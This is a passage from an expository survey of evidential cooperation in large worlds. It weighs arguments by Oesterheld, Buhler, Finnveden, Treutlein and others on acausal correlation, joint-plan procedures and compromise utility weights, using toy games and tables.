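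Oesterheld also reports data from the survey of philosophers, which asked about both Newcomb's problem and the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five). The two sets of answers correlated too weakly to be of interest. Answers to Newcomb's problem also correlated only slightly with the philosophers' other views. For example, the correlation was 0.125 between taking both boxes and atheism, and 0.15 between taking one box and seeing one's own work as Wittgensteinian. At least among philosophers, then, someone's answer to Newcomb's problem is very weak evidence about their other beliefs.

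This is evidence about only the first of Buhler's three conditions, compatible decision theories. He complains that Oesterheld often seems to treat this condition as sufficient. Two philosophers who would both take one box in Newcomb's problem may still weigh evidence differently and disagree about how much a distant agent resembles them. It is quite possible that decision theories are independent of values but that the habits that determine how people apply those theories depend on them.

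Oesterheld accepts that values and decision algorithms may be correlated to some extent in practice. He asks whether superrational agents would form clusters, especially if correlations are strongest among those with the same values. But he thinks it very unlikely that the connection is strong enough to make much difference to the importance of superrationality. The FAQ, however, describes it as plausible that there are several clusters of decision-making processes and that an agent has influence only within its own cluster. This would hinder exchange only to the extent that each cluster has its own values.

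In DiGiovanni's model, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values, which supports the opposite conclusion. Buhler says that DiGiovanni's essay supersedes his own post and "makes the same case, better".

A large difference of this kind is easy to produce. Suppose every agent initially has a 50% chance of cooperating. A factor shared by all the agents, such as the quality of the argument for ECL, raises or lowers this chance by s. A factor shared only by agents with the same values, such as a temperament or an intellectual tradition, raises or lowers it by t. Each factor is equally likely to raise or lower the chance, and the factors are independent of each other. An agent's influence is then 4s² on someone with other values and 4(s² + t²) on someone with the same values, so the ratio of the first to the second is s²/(s² + t²).

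| Shift from what all share (s) | Shift from what only value-sharers have in common (t) | Influence on other values | Influence on own values | Ratio | Leverage each side needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 17 |

The last column assumes two large populations with equal leverage. Because the shifts are squared, moderate differences between them have large effects on the ratio. If the factors shared only by agents with the same values matter twice as much as the factors shared by everyone, the ratio falls to a fifth. If they matter four times as much, each side must be able to give the other about 17 times what it gives up. Oesterheld may therefore be right that values and ways of deciding are mostly independent in principle, while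 DiGiovanni is right that the remaining connection rules out most exchanges.

Neither side has measured anything like s and t, and it isn't obvious how anyone could. Researchers could ask people with different moral views to make sacrifices in games with different options, and see how closely their choices follow a shared argument. But the participants would all be human, and would have far more history in common than most of the agents ECL is about.

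### Negative correlation

If correlation can fall to zero as agents become less alike, it might also become negative. Oesterheld grants that a few agents may reason much as he does and then do the opposite of what he would, but he doesn't expect many, because such agents make little evolutionary sense.

Oesterheld argues that an agent can't make everyone else cooperate by making herself choose the opposite of what they do and then defecting. Changing herself gives her no power over the others that she didn't already have, just as someone who commits to saying the hundredth digit of pi can't make that digit a 6 by saying "6". If her choices were uncorrelated with the others' beforehand, she gains nothing that she wouldn't gain by simply defecting. If they were positively correlated, her decision to change herself is evidence that the others are doing the same, and she should expect much more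 defection.

He also calculates how much negative correlation a group can contain. Count cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0. The variance of the total number of cooperators is the sum of all the agents' variances plus the sum of all the covariances between them, and it can't be negative. No single agent's variance can exceed 1/4. Among n agents, the average covariance between two of them must therefore be at least

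−1 / [4(n − 1)],

whereas it can be as high as +1/4. With a million agents, the lower limit is about −0.00000025. In terms of influence, if all the agents are equally likely to cooperate, an average agent's cooperation can reduce the expected number of other cooperators by at most one, but could increase it by as many as 999,999. Oesterheld suggests that an agent who doesn't know whether her correlations are positive or negative might therefore act as if they were positive, because much more is at stake if they are. He isn't sure that this argument works.

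The limit is less reassuring about exchange than it appears, because it applies to an average over all pairs. Suppose half of the agents care about art and half about relieving suffering, and that agents always make the same choice as the rest of their half and the opposite choice to the other half. The limit allows this, since the average covariance is exactly at the lower limit, yet every agent has an influence of −1 on everyone it might trade with. The limit is more reassuring if there are many value systems. With ten groups of equal size, each acting as one, the average correlation between groups can't be below about −0.11.

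Two groups can make opposite choices about cooperating when their options differ, though this would be strange if both simply chose between "cooperate" and "defect". Suppose reasoners like A and B are equally likely to be very fond of art or not. If they are, A funds art with probability 0.6 and B makes medicines with probability 0.2, because B would rather make paints. If they aren't, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5. A's gift is then evidence that reasoners like her are fond of art, and her influence on B's making medicines is −0.09. The same taste makes both agents more likely to do what B wants, which means cooperating for A and defecting for B.

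Oesterheld's principle about reasons implies that A has this problem only to the extent that she funds art because she likes it. But she can rarely be sure of her motives.

### Too little, or too uncertain, to act on

Most of this counts against the strong conclusion but not the weak one. Buhler's version of the weak conclusion doesn't depend on a low ratio. He argues that ECL should change what Alice does only if she has correlates with different values, can find out what those values are and how common each is, and knows of actions that serve the resulting mixture of values better than pursuing her own would. He focuses on whether she can find out their values, and thinks she can't.

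The easiest way would be to assume that Alice's correlates are a fair sample. The FAQ suggests that even if humans can cooperate with only a narrow set of agents, those agents' values might be roughly representative of the values of all civilisations that evolved and their digital descendants. Buhler directs his argument about origins against this idea. He also rejects the weaker assumption that the correlates who don't share Alice's values are a fair sample. Very few paths lead to being entangled with Alice, and it would be surprising if agents with all sorts of values were equally likely to take them.

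Alice could instead try to trace those paths and predict the values at the end of each. Buhler thinks this would take extremely accurate simulations, because small accidents can change where a path leads. The simulations would probably use more resources than she could gain, and she would learn nothing from them about anyone else's correlates. If she acts on a rough guess, he thinks she is more likely to be a "sucker" than to profit. He therefore thinks she should assume by default that ECL makes no difference, and act on her own values until somebody produces good evidence to the contrary.

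An exchange may not be worthwhile if the participants have to guess whom to help. Suppose Alice thinks she would get back ten times what she gives up if everyone involved knew whom to help. If her correlates have to guess among 20 value systems, and each has a one in 20 chance of choosing hers, she can expect to get back only half of what she gives up.

Oesterheld anticipates a simpler form of this objection, that we can never be certain enough about anyone else's values to spend resources on them. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth value many different things, and whatever you value, some other values are probably about as common, so you have no special reason to think yours are the usual ones elsewhere. By contrast, someone from a planet where everybody had the same values might reasonably give little weight to any other particular set.

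This is a good reply if agents correlate regardless of their values. It is weaker against Buhler, because he is concerned with how common different values are among Alice's correlates, not in the universe as a whole. Alice knows that some of her correlates share her values, since her near-copies do. She can't be sure of this for any other values, so her own do have a special status.

Oesterheld thinks that people can learn something about what distant agents value. They can study human values, especially those of people who accept superrationality, and then ask which of these biological and cultural evolution would tend to produce elsewhere. He cites a study in which Paul Bain and colleagues asked people how various changes, such as legalising marijuana, would affect society in 2050. Only the belief that a change would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted support for it. Oesterheld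 treats such findings as illustrations rather than guidance. He acknowledges that most superrational agents may be nothing like humans, and that the few on Earth may owe their values to accidents of history.

Even a good guess about B's values might not be enough for A to help B. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so an attempt to serve them could fail completely if it left out one small part. For example, a mind that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. Oesterheld points out that people manage to help one another even though hardly anyone can describe their own values in detail. But they can ask what the other person wants and see how the help turns out, and A can do neither with B.

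The problem is less severe for actions that benefit many value systems at once, since Alice doesn't have to choose among the 20. The FAQ recommends that people now look for such actions, such as taking a more pluralistic view of morality, and leave the details to later generations. Oesterheld similarly notes that one can help others without knowing what they value, by making better-informed successors more likely to cooperate. Buhler doubts that there is any such "low-hanging fruit" for Alice, but he argues mainly that particular values are hard to predict, which matters less for actions that don't depend on predicting them.

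Uncertainty alone is also not a reason for Alice to do nothing. Suppose she and her counterparts can give each other ten times what they give up, so that they gain if the ratio of influences is above 0.1. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the ratio is zero and a 30% chance that it is 0.5. Her average estimate is 0.15, so cooperating is worthwhile even though she thinks it will probably achieve nothing. Buhler's default would be right if her average were below 0.1, but he needs a reason for such a low estimate beyond the fact that nobody knows the ratio.

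The calculation assumes that Alice can assign such probabilities. Someone who is clueless, in the philosophical sense, can't say even roughly whether an action's unpredictable effects are good or bad overall. The FAQ argues that this problem is no worse for ECL than for other efforts to do good, because if the universe is large and acausal influence is real, Alice's choices have strange distant effects whether or not she takes part in ECL. The FAQ also considers someone who would be clueless if she had such influence, and therefore decides to act as if she had none. It expresses discomfort with this policy, which would also commit her to many other dubious assumptions.

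These replies won't satisfy critics who reject precise probabilities altogether. Buhler now sees the beginnings of his later concerns about cluelessness in his post. DiGiovanni thinks his essay "basically holds up" but doesn't consider the topic very important, and he regards the uncritical acceptance of precise Bayesian probabilities as a far deeper mistake. If Alice's evidence narrows the ratio only to somewhere between 0 and 0.5, without favouring any value in that range, she has no average to compare with 0.1. It is then unclear why she should help others, but equally unclear why she should act on her own values by default, since that choice also has acausal effects.

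The FAQ cites an estimate by Oesterheld, who supports ECL, that for his values, acting on ECL is worth roughly as much as multiplying his resources, and those of the like-minded agents he strongly influences, by between 1.5 and 5. The FAQ accepts that different options make ECL less valuable by adding uncertainty and reducing the number of possible partners, but its best guess is that they don't make ECL irrelevant. The main reason it gives is that agents with very different options may still be in similar positions when they decide whether to commit to helping one another.

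## Choosing a procedure instead of an act

The first proposed remedy for unlike options is to look for a correlation in how the agents decide. A is deciding what to do with money and B what to do with a factory, but if A asks herself whether to look for a plan that suits both of them and then do her part in it, B can ask exactly the same question. Finnveden arrives at this remedy by counting thinking a certain thought, or deciding by a certain method, as an action. Such actions have obvious counterparts even among agents whose other options don't correspond.

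### A joint plan

Finnveden describes an ideal procedure, which real agents would only approximate. For A, it goes like this:

1. She considers all the other agents who are trying to decide what to do, and looks for a joint plan that gives each of them, and her, a part.
2. She keeps only plans that she expects to serve her values better than simply pursuing them would. A plan can do this only by making others more likely to do their parts, so she estimates how much more likely they are to follow a procedure like hers if she follows it.
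3. She keeps only plans from which every other participant would also expect to gain, by its own estimate of its influence. She therefore has to estimate how much influence B thinks it has on her.
4. From what remains she picks a plan that is fair and Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan would be better for one participant without being worse for another. It should also be a plan that the others will find. Either it stands out as the natural choice, or it still works if their calculations lead them to slightly different plans.
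5. She does her part.

Suppose that if A gives to the arts, she loses 10 units of what she cares about and B gains 40. For each day that the factory spends on medicines, B loses 2 units and A gains 3. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Both would then accept seven, eight or nine days of medicines, so, as with Alice and Bob, they have to choose among acceptable deals on grounds of fairness. They don't need to know whether a tenth of a budget "corresponds" to a tenth of a factory's output.

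Finnveden expects correlation because the argument for the procedure is so general. An agent who follows the procedure departs from her own priorities only when she expects her values to gain, and the argument doesn't depend on details such as art, money or factories. So it seems plausible that A's decision to follow the procedure is closely analogous to B's.

But A has to estimate the 50 percentage points for herself at step 2, by judging how far agents who consider such a procedure decide alike. If her estimate is 5 instead, she needs at least 67 days of medicines and B won't agree to even one, so she finds no plan. Critics who think influence is close to zero can accept every step and still expect A to keep her money.

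The requirement that others find the same plan is also demanding. Oesterheld adapts a puzzle of Hofstadter's in which 20 players each receive a letter. If exactly five of them reply, those five get a billion dollars each; otherwise nobody gets anything. If nothing distinguishes the players, their best strategy is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time. If the letters are numbered 1 to 20, the players are certain to succeed if they all settle on the same five numbers. The numbers 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12 would work as well as 1 to 5, but 1 to 5 stand out, and nobody would expect anyone else to think of the other set.

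Here one rule gives different players different things to do, which is what A and B need. Their case is harder, though, because A can break her rule and keep the money. Player 12 gains nothing by breaking the rule, since a sixth reply would cancel all the prizes.

### Simpler rules

Gloor (2018), in *Cooperation heuristics*, proposes that agents adopt shared rules of thumb. The post, which came with a warning that it was "half-baked and unpolished", grew out of the CLR draft that listed many asymmetries between cooperators. The draft's example of such a rule is to help the values of other superrational cooperators when you can do them considerable good while giving up little, and not to harm those values for small gains. The rule is easy to follow and unlikely to go badly wrong, but it is vague, and Gloor concedes that the gains would be far from the largest possible even if everyone followed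 it.

Oesterheld lists several more rules. One is that cooperators who are evenly divided on an issue should stop spending resources on it. He illustrates this with Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control take the parts of their budgets that would offset each other and give that money to something both sides value. His most demanding rule is to ask of any policy decision whether cooperators with other values would plausibly have made it too.

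With a rule like this, A doesn't have to estimate what B believes about its influence on her. The drawback is that each agent decides for itself what counts as low cost. Under Gloor's rule, A might give a tenth of her budget while B makes medicines only on days when the factory would otherwise stand idle.

Gloor also warns against replacing the rule with a list of approved projects. People who hear that a project is "good for" cooperation may put all their effort into it without checking whether they are well placed to do something else. Even if each project benefits the cooperators as a whole, those whose values are rare or hard to serve could lose, because nobody looks for chances to help them. One suggested remedy is that, with a small probability proportional to how common an unfamiliar set of values is, an agent spends time finding out what would help those values. Two agents who adopt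 this rule may end up doing entirely different things, and neither knows beforehand what it will do.

### Whether a new description adds correlation

Chi and Aldred give an example in which a change of description seems to do all the work. Three agents are copies of one language model, and their prompts differ only in which agent each is told that it is. Their options are:

| | Do nothing | Alternative |
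|---|---|---|
| **First agent** | Keeps $1 | Claps her hands, and the second agent gets $4 |
| **Second agent** | Keeps $1 | Whirrs her antenna, and the third agent gets $5 |
| **Third agent** | Keeps $2 | Stamps her wheel, and the first agent gets $7 |

No two of them have the same options or can help each other. Chi and Aldred propose that the first agent describe her choice as keeping money or giving it. The others, who think as she does, will probably describe theirs the same way. If she gives, the third agent probably gives too, so she can expect about $7 instead of $1.

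This seems right for near-identical copies. When influence is weaker, describing all three choices as "giving" hides the fact that they are not equally attractive. Suppose each agent's influence on the one who can help her is 0.3. The first agent would expect $2.10 in return for her $1, and the second $1.20 in return for hers. The third would expect only $1.50 in return for $2, so she keeps her money. The first agent's $7 could come only from the third, so the first has no reason to clap, and then the second has no reason to whirr.

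Under EDT, describing A's gift as "following the procedure" can't by itself make medicines more likely. The new description may help her notice a correlation she had overlooked, but it creates a new one only if it changes what she does or why she does it.

A resolution about how to decide can change A's influence on B by changing why she acts. In the gallery version of the earlier example, A would probably have funded art for her own enjoyment, so her influence on B was only 0.14. If she resolves to disregard her enjoyment, her influence rises to the original 0.56. Yet she gains no medicines on average, because B's chance of making them, before she knows what she will conclude, is 0.45 in both versions. Her gift is now stronger evidence that B will make them, but her refusal is also stronger evidence that B won't, and the two effects balance out.

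So A's adoption of the procedure has to be evidence that B adopts a similar one. A must have been able to decline, and she must adopt the procedure before she knows what it will require of her. If she works out the plan first and adopts it because her own part is small, she resembles agents who adopt plans in which their parts are small, rather than the agents whose sacrifices she was hoping for.

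A must also keep to the procedure when her part turns out to be expensive, and this brings back the problem of screening off. Once A knows that she has adopted the procedure, funding art is evidence only about whether B, if it has adopted the procedure too, carries out its part. If each agent's follow-through depends only on its own private moods, A's influence is zero, and EDT now advises her to keep the money. B would reason the same way. If both can foresee this, neither has really adopted the procedure.

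The remedy therefore requires agents who have similar resolve or can bind themselves. According to CLR's draft, this is hard for people, who may lose social standing by following through, and "illusory commitments" weaken or even destroy the expected gains.

FDT needs a similar change. As with the shared step in an earlier section, an FDT agent would have to suppose a different answer to "Should I adopt this procedure?" rather than just a different final act.

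Chi and Aldred mention reasons to think that an agent can use only a small part of its total acausal influence, which would further limit what adoption can achieve. Suppose A has always given to charity out of kindness, and kind people elsewhere tend to give when she does. To use that correlation, she has to think about it. But once she gives because of what she has concluded about acausal influence, her reason for giving differs from theirs, and her gift is evidence mainly about agents who also reason about acausal influence. If her giving used to correlate with that of 1,000 agents, and only 20 of them ever consider such arguments, she can use only her influence on those 20.

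Finnveden's procedure consists of reasoning about acausal influence, so an agent who adopts it can use any influence that comes with doing so, but only over agents who reason similarly. Gloor's rule is also sensible advice for people who have never heard of acausal cooperation, so it appears to offer influence over many more agents. But if A follows it only for acausal reasons, she learns little from her own choice about people who follow it out of good manners.

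### From adopting to helping

Suppose that B adopts the procedure with probability 0.75 if A does and 0.25 if she doesn't, so A's influence on B's adoption is 0.5. How much of that reaches the factory depends on two other things. An agent that has adopted the procedure may act on its plan only some of the time, and pursue its own values otherwise. The plans may also fail to fit, in which case each agent's plan has it do something that costs just as much but is worth nothing to the other. If these things happen independently of each other, the results are:

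| How often each acts on its plan | How often the plans fit | Rise in the chance of medicines if A adopts | What the medicines must be worth to A, if her part costs her 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 0.50 | More than 2 |
| 80% | Always | 0.40 | More than 2 |
| Always | 50% | 0.25 | More than 4 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.20 | More than 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.125 | More than 4 |

The correlation falls from row to row, but backing out and carrying out the wrong plan affect the value of adopting differently. An agent that backs out gives no help but also sacrifices nothing, so if both back out equally often, the benefits and sacrifices shrink in the same proportion. An agent that carries out the wrong plan makes the full sacrifice for something the other doesn't want. Adopting is also less worthwhile for an agent who follows through more often than the other. If A always acts on her plan and B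 does so half the time, the medicines must be worth more than 4 to A for her to gain by adopting, even when the plans always fit.

Oesterheld makes a related point about half-hearted cooperation. In ordinary cooperation, people can benefit from seeming more helpful than they are, because others respond to what they see, but distant agents can't see them. Someone who talks at length about cooperation without trying to achieve much for other values has evidence that others are doing the same. Similarly, someone who spends her time worrying about how others might cheat has evidence that they are doing that too.

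He also thinks distant agents are especially unlikely to arrive at the same plan, because they know different things about the universe and about each other's values. A perfect plan can be disastrous if some participants don't follow it accurately. The danger is greatest when one agent's part is useless without another's, as in the puzzle of the 20 letters. A and B face less of this danger, since a gift to the arts is worth the same to B whatever B does with the factory, but A must still pick something B wants.

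### Rules made to measure

Dennis, the player in the donation game who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", has also chosen a procedure, and its wording is the same for everybody. If all 20 players followed it, Dennis would get $43 and the others would get $36 each. That $36 is only $2 less than they would get if Dennis cooperated too, and far more than the $5 they would get if everyone defected.

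His rule therefore passes most of Finnveden's tests. Every player does better under it than if everyone pursued their own interests, and no alternative is better for the others without being worse for Dennis. But the rule is unfair, and nobody else would arrive at it, because the same reasoning leads Dana to exempt Dana instead. If all 20 players exempt themselves, everyone defects and gets $5.

A rule can be tailored to one agent without naming it. When agents' situations differ, the rule can refer to any feature that only one of them has, and the agent may not notice that it has picked such a feature. CLR's draft calls this "superrationalizing", where the rule that guides you is not the one you think you follow. Its example involves two imaginary groups. The Straightforwardists want things that most other cooperators also want, while the Complicatedists want things that few others understand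 or care about.

The Straightforwardists decide that rough thinking is good enough and that everyone should do whatever benefits many value systems. They expect others to think equally roughly, which would benefit them. But they settled for rough thinking because it suited them, and the Complicatedists have no such reason. The Complicatedists adopt a rule of taking special care of neglected values, and they are wrong to expect the Straightforwardists to share their worry.

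This mistake can also hurt the agents who make it. Suppose the Complicatedists support a project that most cooperators want but that does nothing for Complicatedism. They reason that if they are conscientious enough to do this, others will be conscientious enough to look for ways to help them. This reasoning would be sound if they had compared the project with less obvious things they were well placed to do. But if they chose it because it was the easiest to think of, their choice is evidence that others also do what is easiest to think of, which will never be helping Complicatedism.

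Gloor tentatively concludes that it is safer to work on goals that several value systems already share, especially if one's own is among them, than to sacrifice some of one's own goals for those of other value systems. The second kind of exchange probably offers larger gains, since people can often arrange the first by ordinary means. Unfortunately, A and B need the second kind.

### Rival procedures and the excluded third

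Finnveden lists several problems with the joint-plan procedure. It is easiest to defend when everyone knows what everyone else believes, and may not work when agents are making wild guesses about each other's beliefs, including their beliefs about beliefs. It is also unclear whether a crude but sincere attempt at the procedure is evidence that others are carrying out much more advanced versions. For example, A might roughly compare three plans while B searches millions. More sophisticated agents might also change the procedure so much on reflection that their version would have little in common with A's besides the intention.

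Another fault is that A compares following the procedure with only one alternative, which is pursuing her own values. She could also adopt a different cooperative procedure that serves her better. Finnveden illustrates this with a game for three players, here called Ida, Jon and Kay. Each has a button:

- Ida's takes $1 each from her and Kay and gives Jon $3.
- Jon's takes $1 each from him and Kay and gives Ida $3.
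- Kay's takes $1 from her and gives $1 each to Ida and Jon.

They can also send one another money. The results before any such transfers are:

| Who presses | Ida | Jon | Kay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ida and Jon | $2 | $2 | −$2 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$3 |

If Ida, Jon and Kay follow the procedure exactly, they should reach a plan that leaves each of them with more than nothing. For example, they could all press, and Ida and Jon could each send Kay $2, so that everyone ends up with $1. But Ida can reason that if she adopts a procedure that includes Jon and ignores Kay, Jon will probably do the same, and then she gets $2. Finnveden thinks this outcome is more likely. No transfers can prevent it, because Ida and Jon want at least $4 between them, Kay wants at least $0, and there is only $3 to share.

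Unlike Dennis's rule, Ida's fits with Jon's, because Jon's version of "leave out whoever isn't useful to me" also leaves out Kay. A self-serving rule can still correlate usefully with another agent's, as long as the two agents' interests coincide.

Kay might still reduce her loss. If she expects the others to cooperate whatever she does, she can press her button, hoping this is evidence that they will compensate her. If they send her $1.50 in total, she ends up with −$1.50 instead of −$2, and each of them ends up with $2.25. Finnveden doesn't know how to build this reasoning into a general procedure, or whether Kay would be right to believe it.

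*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats the same problem more formally. It calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no group of participants can all do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves. The Nash bargaining solution sometimes fails this test. Whether any stable compromise exists depends on what the remaining agents do when a group leaves. Suppose the group must expect the remaining agents to do whatever is worst for it while still serving the remaining agents' own interests efficiently. Then a stable compromise always exists, provided each agent's contribution to the others' values adds to the rest. If the group can instead expect the remaining agents to go back to pursuing their own values separately, there may be no stable compromise.

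If Ida and Jon will cooperate without Kay, she should compare any offer with −$2, so −$1.50 is an improvement. If her refusal would end all cooperation, she should compare offers with $0, and no offer that satisfies the other two is good enough. Negotiators could find out which is true, but distant agents never negotiate, so it is unclear what "no deal" means for them. If the group of all cooperators isn't stable, each agent also has to guess which smaller groups the others think they belong to.

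Exclusion looks less attractive to an agent who might be excluded herself. Oesterheld warns that if we look for rules that exclude other cooperators for our own benefit, we have reason to expect them to do the same to us. He makes an exception for agents who don't cooperate superrationally, because every cooperator knows that a rule excluding such agents will never apply to her. Suppose Ida plays many games like this one and is in Kay's position in a third of them. If all the players exclude whoever is in that position, she averages about $0.67 a game. If they all press their buttons every time, she averages $1. This gives her a reason to prefer the inclusive rule, unless she knows that she will never be in Kay's position.

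## Judging every option by one impartial standard

Agents with different options could also agree on how to evaluate outcomes. If A and B use the same standard, each can apply it to their own options without knowing which of the other's acts corresponds to theirs. Oesterheld recommends this approach for agents who differ, and introduces it with a puzzle about cake.

### Dividing cakes without talking

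Three players who make decisions in strongly correlated ways own strawberry and vanilla cakes. They know one another's tastes and holdings, and can send each other any fraction of their cakes. But they can't communicate, and each must send cake before she receives any.

| | Owns | Value to her of a strawberry cake | Value to her of a vanilla cake | Value of what she owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 | 3 |
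| **Player 2** | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Player 3** | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under CDT, the players all keep their own cakes. They would all be better off if player 1 had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 had one strawberry and player 3 had two vanilla, since their shares would be worth 5, 4 and 2 to them respectively. If player 1 then traded the strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, player 1's share would be worth 6 and player 3's would still be worth 2. Infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off than they started.

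Suppose player 1 sends her strawberry cake to player 2, who has no strawberry cake to send back. The gift costs player 1 1 unit and is worth 4 to player 2. Player 2 could send one vanilla cake, which would cost her as much as the gift cost player 1. She could also send two, which would be worth 4 to player 1, or one and a half, which would be half of her cakes, the same share player 1 gave away. It is unclear which of these the gift makes more likely, or how much each player deserves.

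### The compromise utility function

Oesterheld thinks calculating expected values conditional on each act isn't feasible in such cases. He replaces them with a simpler criterion, the compromise utility function u\*, which assigns a value to every combination of the participants' acts. Each agent looks for the combination with the highest expected value and does her part in it. Because u\* depends less on the details of each agent's situation, he expects it to be easier to say what one agent's adoption of u\* indicates about the others. The criterion tells an agent what to do on the assumption that if she adopts it, everyone else does too. He notes that this assumption may not hold.

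He makes one assumption about u\*: if every participant likes one prospect at least as much as another, then u\* ranks it at least as high. A version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then shows that u\* must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the participants' utility functions,

u\* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

with no negative weights. The theorem requires that the participants and u\* all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility. It doesn't say how large the weights should be, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on her own values.

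Now suppose that each participant's utility is a sum of local parts, one for each agent's act. Write uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) for what agent j's act is worth to agent i. Distant agents can't get in each other's way, so this is a more natural assumption for them than for people who interact. Substituting the local parts into u\* and changing the order of addition gives

u\* = Σᵢ λᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = Σⱼ [ Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢⱼ(aⱼ) ].

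Each square bracket contains only one agent's act, so the total is highest when every agent maximises her own bracket. A only has to use the agreed weights to compare what her money could do for relieving suffering and for supporting art, and she doesn't need to know that B has a factory.

Some goals don't divide into local parts. An average utilitarian wants to maximise average well-being, so whether she welcomes a new society depends on how well off everyone else is. Someone who wants at least one civilisation to prove a certain theorem gains nothing from a second proof. A total utilitarian's goal does divide, because it adds up everyone's well-being, and Oesterheld suspects that the goals of most people who care about distant places mostly divide too. But if even one participant's goals don't divide, neither does u\*, and everybody has to think about what the others are doing. In the theorem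 example, u\* implies that somebody should look for a proof but not who should, so the agents may have to randomise.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

Oesterheld argues that agents waste some of the gains from trade if they adopt a compromise that still favours their own values. Suppose two agents can each take 10 for herself or give the other 12, and each counts the other's values at 80% of her own. Each then values giving at 9.6, so they both keep 10, although they would both have 12 if they weighted all values equally. More generally, agents who still maximise different things could gain by trading again, until they all maximise roughly the same impartial sum. Oesterheld is "moderately confident" that favouring one's own values always wastes something, but says he has no formal proof.

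Johannes Treutlein proves a closely related result in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He assumes that utilities divide into local parts and that each agent maximises some weighted sum of them:

- If all the agents use the same weights, and all the weights are positive, the outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If two agents' weights differ by more than a change of scale, and the set of results that each agent can bring about has a smooth boundary, the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

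Suppose A and B each count their own values double. Each stops helping the other once giving up one more unit would bring the other only 2. If both went slightly further, each would receive 2 for every 1 she gave up, so both stop too early.

The theorem shows that the weights should be the same for everyone, but not that they should be impartial. If A and B both gave art a hundred times as much weight as the relief of suffering, the outcome would be just as efficient as with impartial weights, though A would have little reason to take part.

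The impartial standard also leaves open how much an agent should do for others when her influence on them is weak. Suppose A belongs to a large population and has half as much influence on agents with B's values as on agents who share her own. At the point where A stopped, giving another unit of help would be evidence that her values lose 1 and gain 2 × ½ = 1, so she has no reason to go further. Treutlein's model accounts for weak influence by adding up what each kind of agent expects to receive. In the earlier example with square-root returns, if each agent thinks that three quarters of the others share its values, they all maximise the same sum of expected utilities, but each spends 90% of its resources on its own values.

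### The dispute over weights

Rankings alone don't determine how much weight each participant should get. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026), which is about fair compromises between two parties in conflict, uses the example of Julius Caesar and his fellow consul Bibulus, who often wanted opposite policies. Someone who knew only what each man preferred still wouldn't know how to weigh Caesar's gain against Bibulus's loss.

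Harsanyi proposed giving everyone equal weight. One can defend this as equal treatment, or as what people would choose in an "original position" where they didn't know which participant they would turn out to be. But utility functions have no natural scale, so "equal weights" doesn't settle how much each person's preferences count until someone chooses the scales. For example, Player 2's tastes are the same whether she values strawberry at 4 and vanilla at 1 or at 400 and 100, but the second scale gives her preferences 100 times as much weight in the sum.

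Two popular rules try to set the scales neutrally. Range normalisation gives everyone's worst outcome the value 0 and everyone's best outcome the value 1. Variance normalisation makes everyone's utilities vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes. Applied to the cakes, they lead to these results:

| How the players' utilities are scaled | Strawberry goes to | Vanilla goes to | Who loses |
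|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 3 |
| The same, with player 2's multiplied by 100 | Player 2 | Player 2 | Players 1 and 3 |
| Equal ranges, from no cake to all the cake | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 3 |
| Equal variances, if each cake went to a random player | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 3 |
| Weights of 2, 1 and 4 on the values in the first table | Player 2 or 3 | Player 1 or 3 | Depends on how they break ties |

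Player 3 loses her only cake under both rules, because for each flavour someone else has a stronger taste. The last row shows the only way a weighted sum can leave all three better off. Oesterheld points out that if the players know who owns what, at least one of them gets nothing unless the weights make the sum exactly the same when a flavour goes to one player as when it goes to another. With weights of 2, 1 and 4, giving player 3 everything yields the same sum as the division worth 6, 4 and 2. This difficulty arises because each extra piece of cake is worth as much as the last. With diminishing returns, a small change in the weights usually moves only a little of the cake.

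Oesterheld has two further objections to range normalisation. First, if a millionaire and a beggar count equally, the millionaire devotes half of her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets very little back, so she does better without a compromise. Second, the rule can favour one agent over another even when their resources are equal. Suppose one agent cares almost entirely about a state that is rarely attainable, while the other divides all outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect which kind she gets. The sum will nearly always favour the second agent, because the first agent's utility hardly changes unless her favourite state is attainable.

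Variance normalisation has more theory behind it. Treutlein reports that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord showed that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, it gives all participants the same chance of changing which option comes out best. Treutlein objects that it can still leave someone worse off than no compromise would. In his example, one player loses 1 so that the other can gain 3. That example is slightly unfair, since no outcome in it would have benefited both players. The cake example is a better counterexample, because all three players could have gained.

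Oesterheld prefers to require that everyone gains equally from the compromise. Comparing the gains still takes a common scale, but a poor choice of scale now affects only how the participants share the gains, not whether each of them gains at all. He leaves several questions open:

- It isn't clear what to compare the compromise with. It could be a world where nobody compromises, a world where only this agent refuses, or whatever an agent's decision theory tells her to expect if she refuses.
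- Common or powerful value systems may deserve a larger share. Someone whose values already have many supporters in the compromise may otherwise gain nothing by joining.
- Suitable weights may not exist, as in the case of the cakes.

Requiring equal gains also undermines the main attraction of a shared standard, which is that A can apply it while ignoring B's factory. To calculate weights that give them equal gains, she has to know what B can do for her and what B would give up to do it.

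### Bargaining over outcomes

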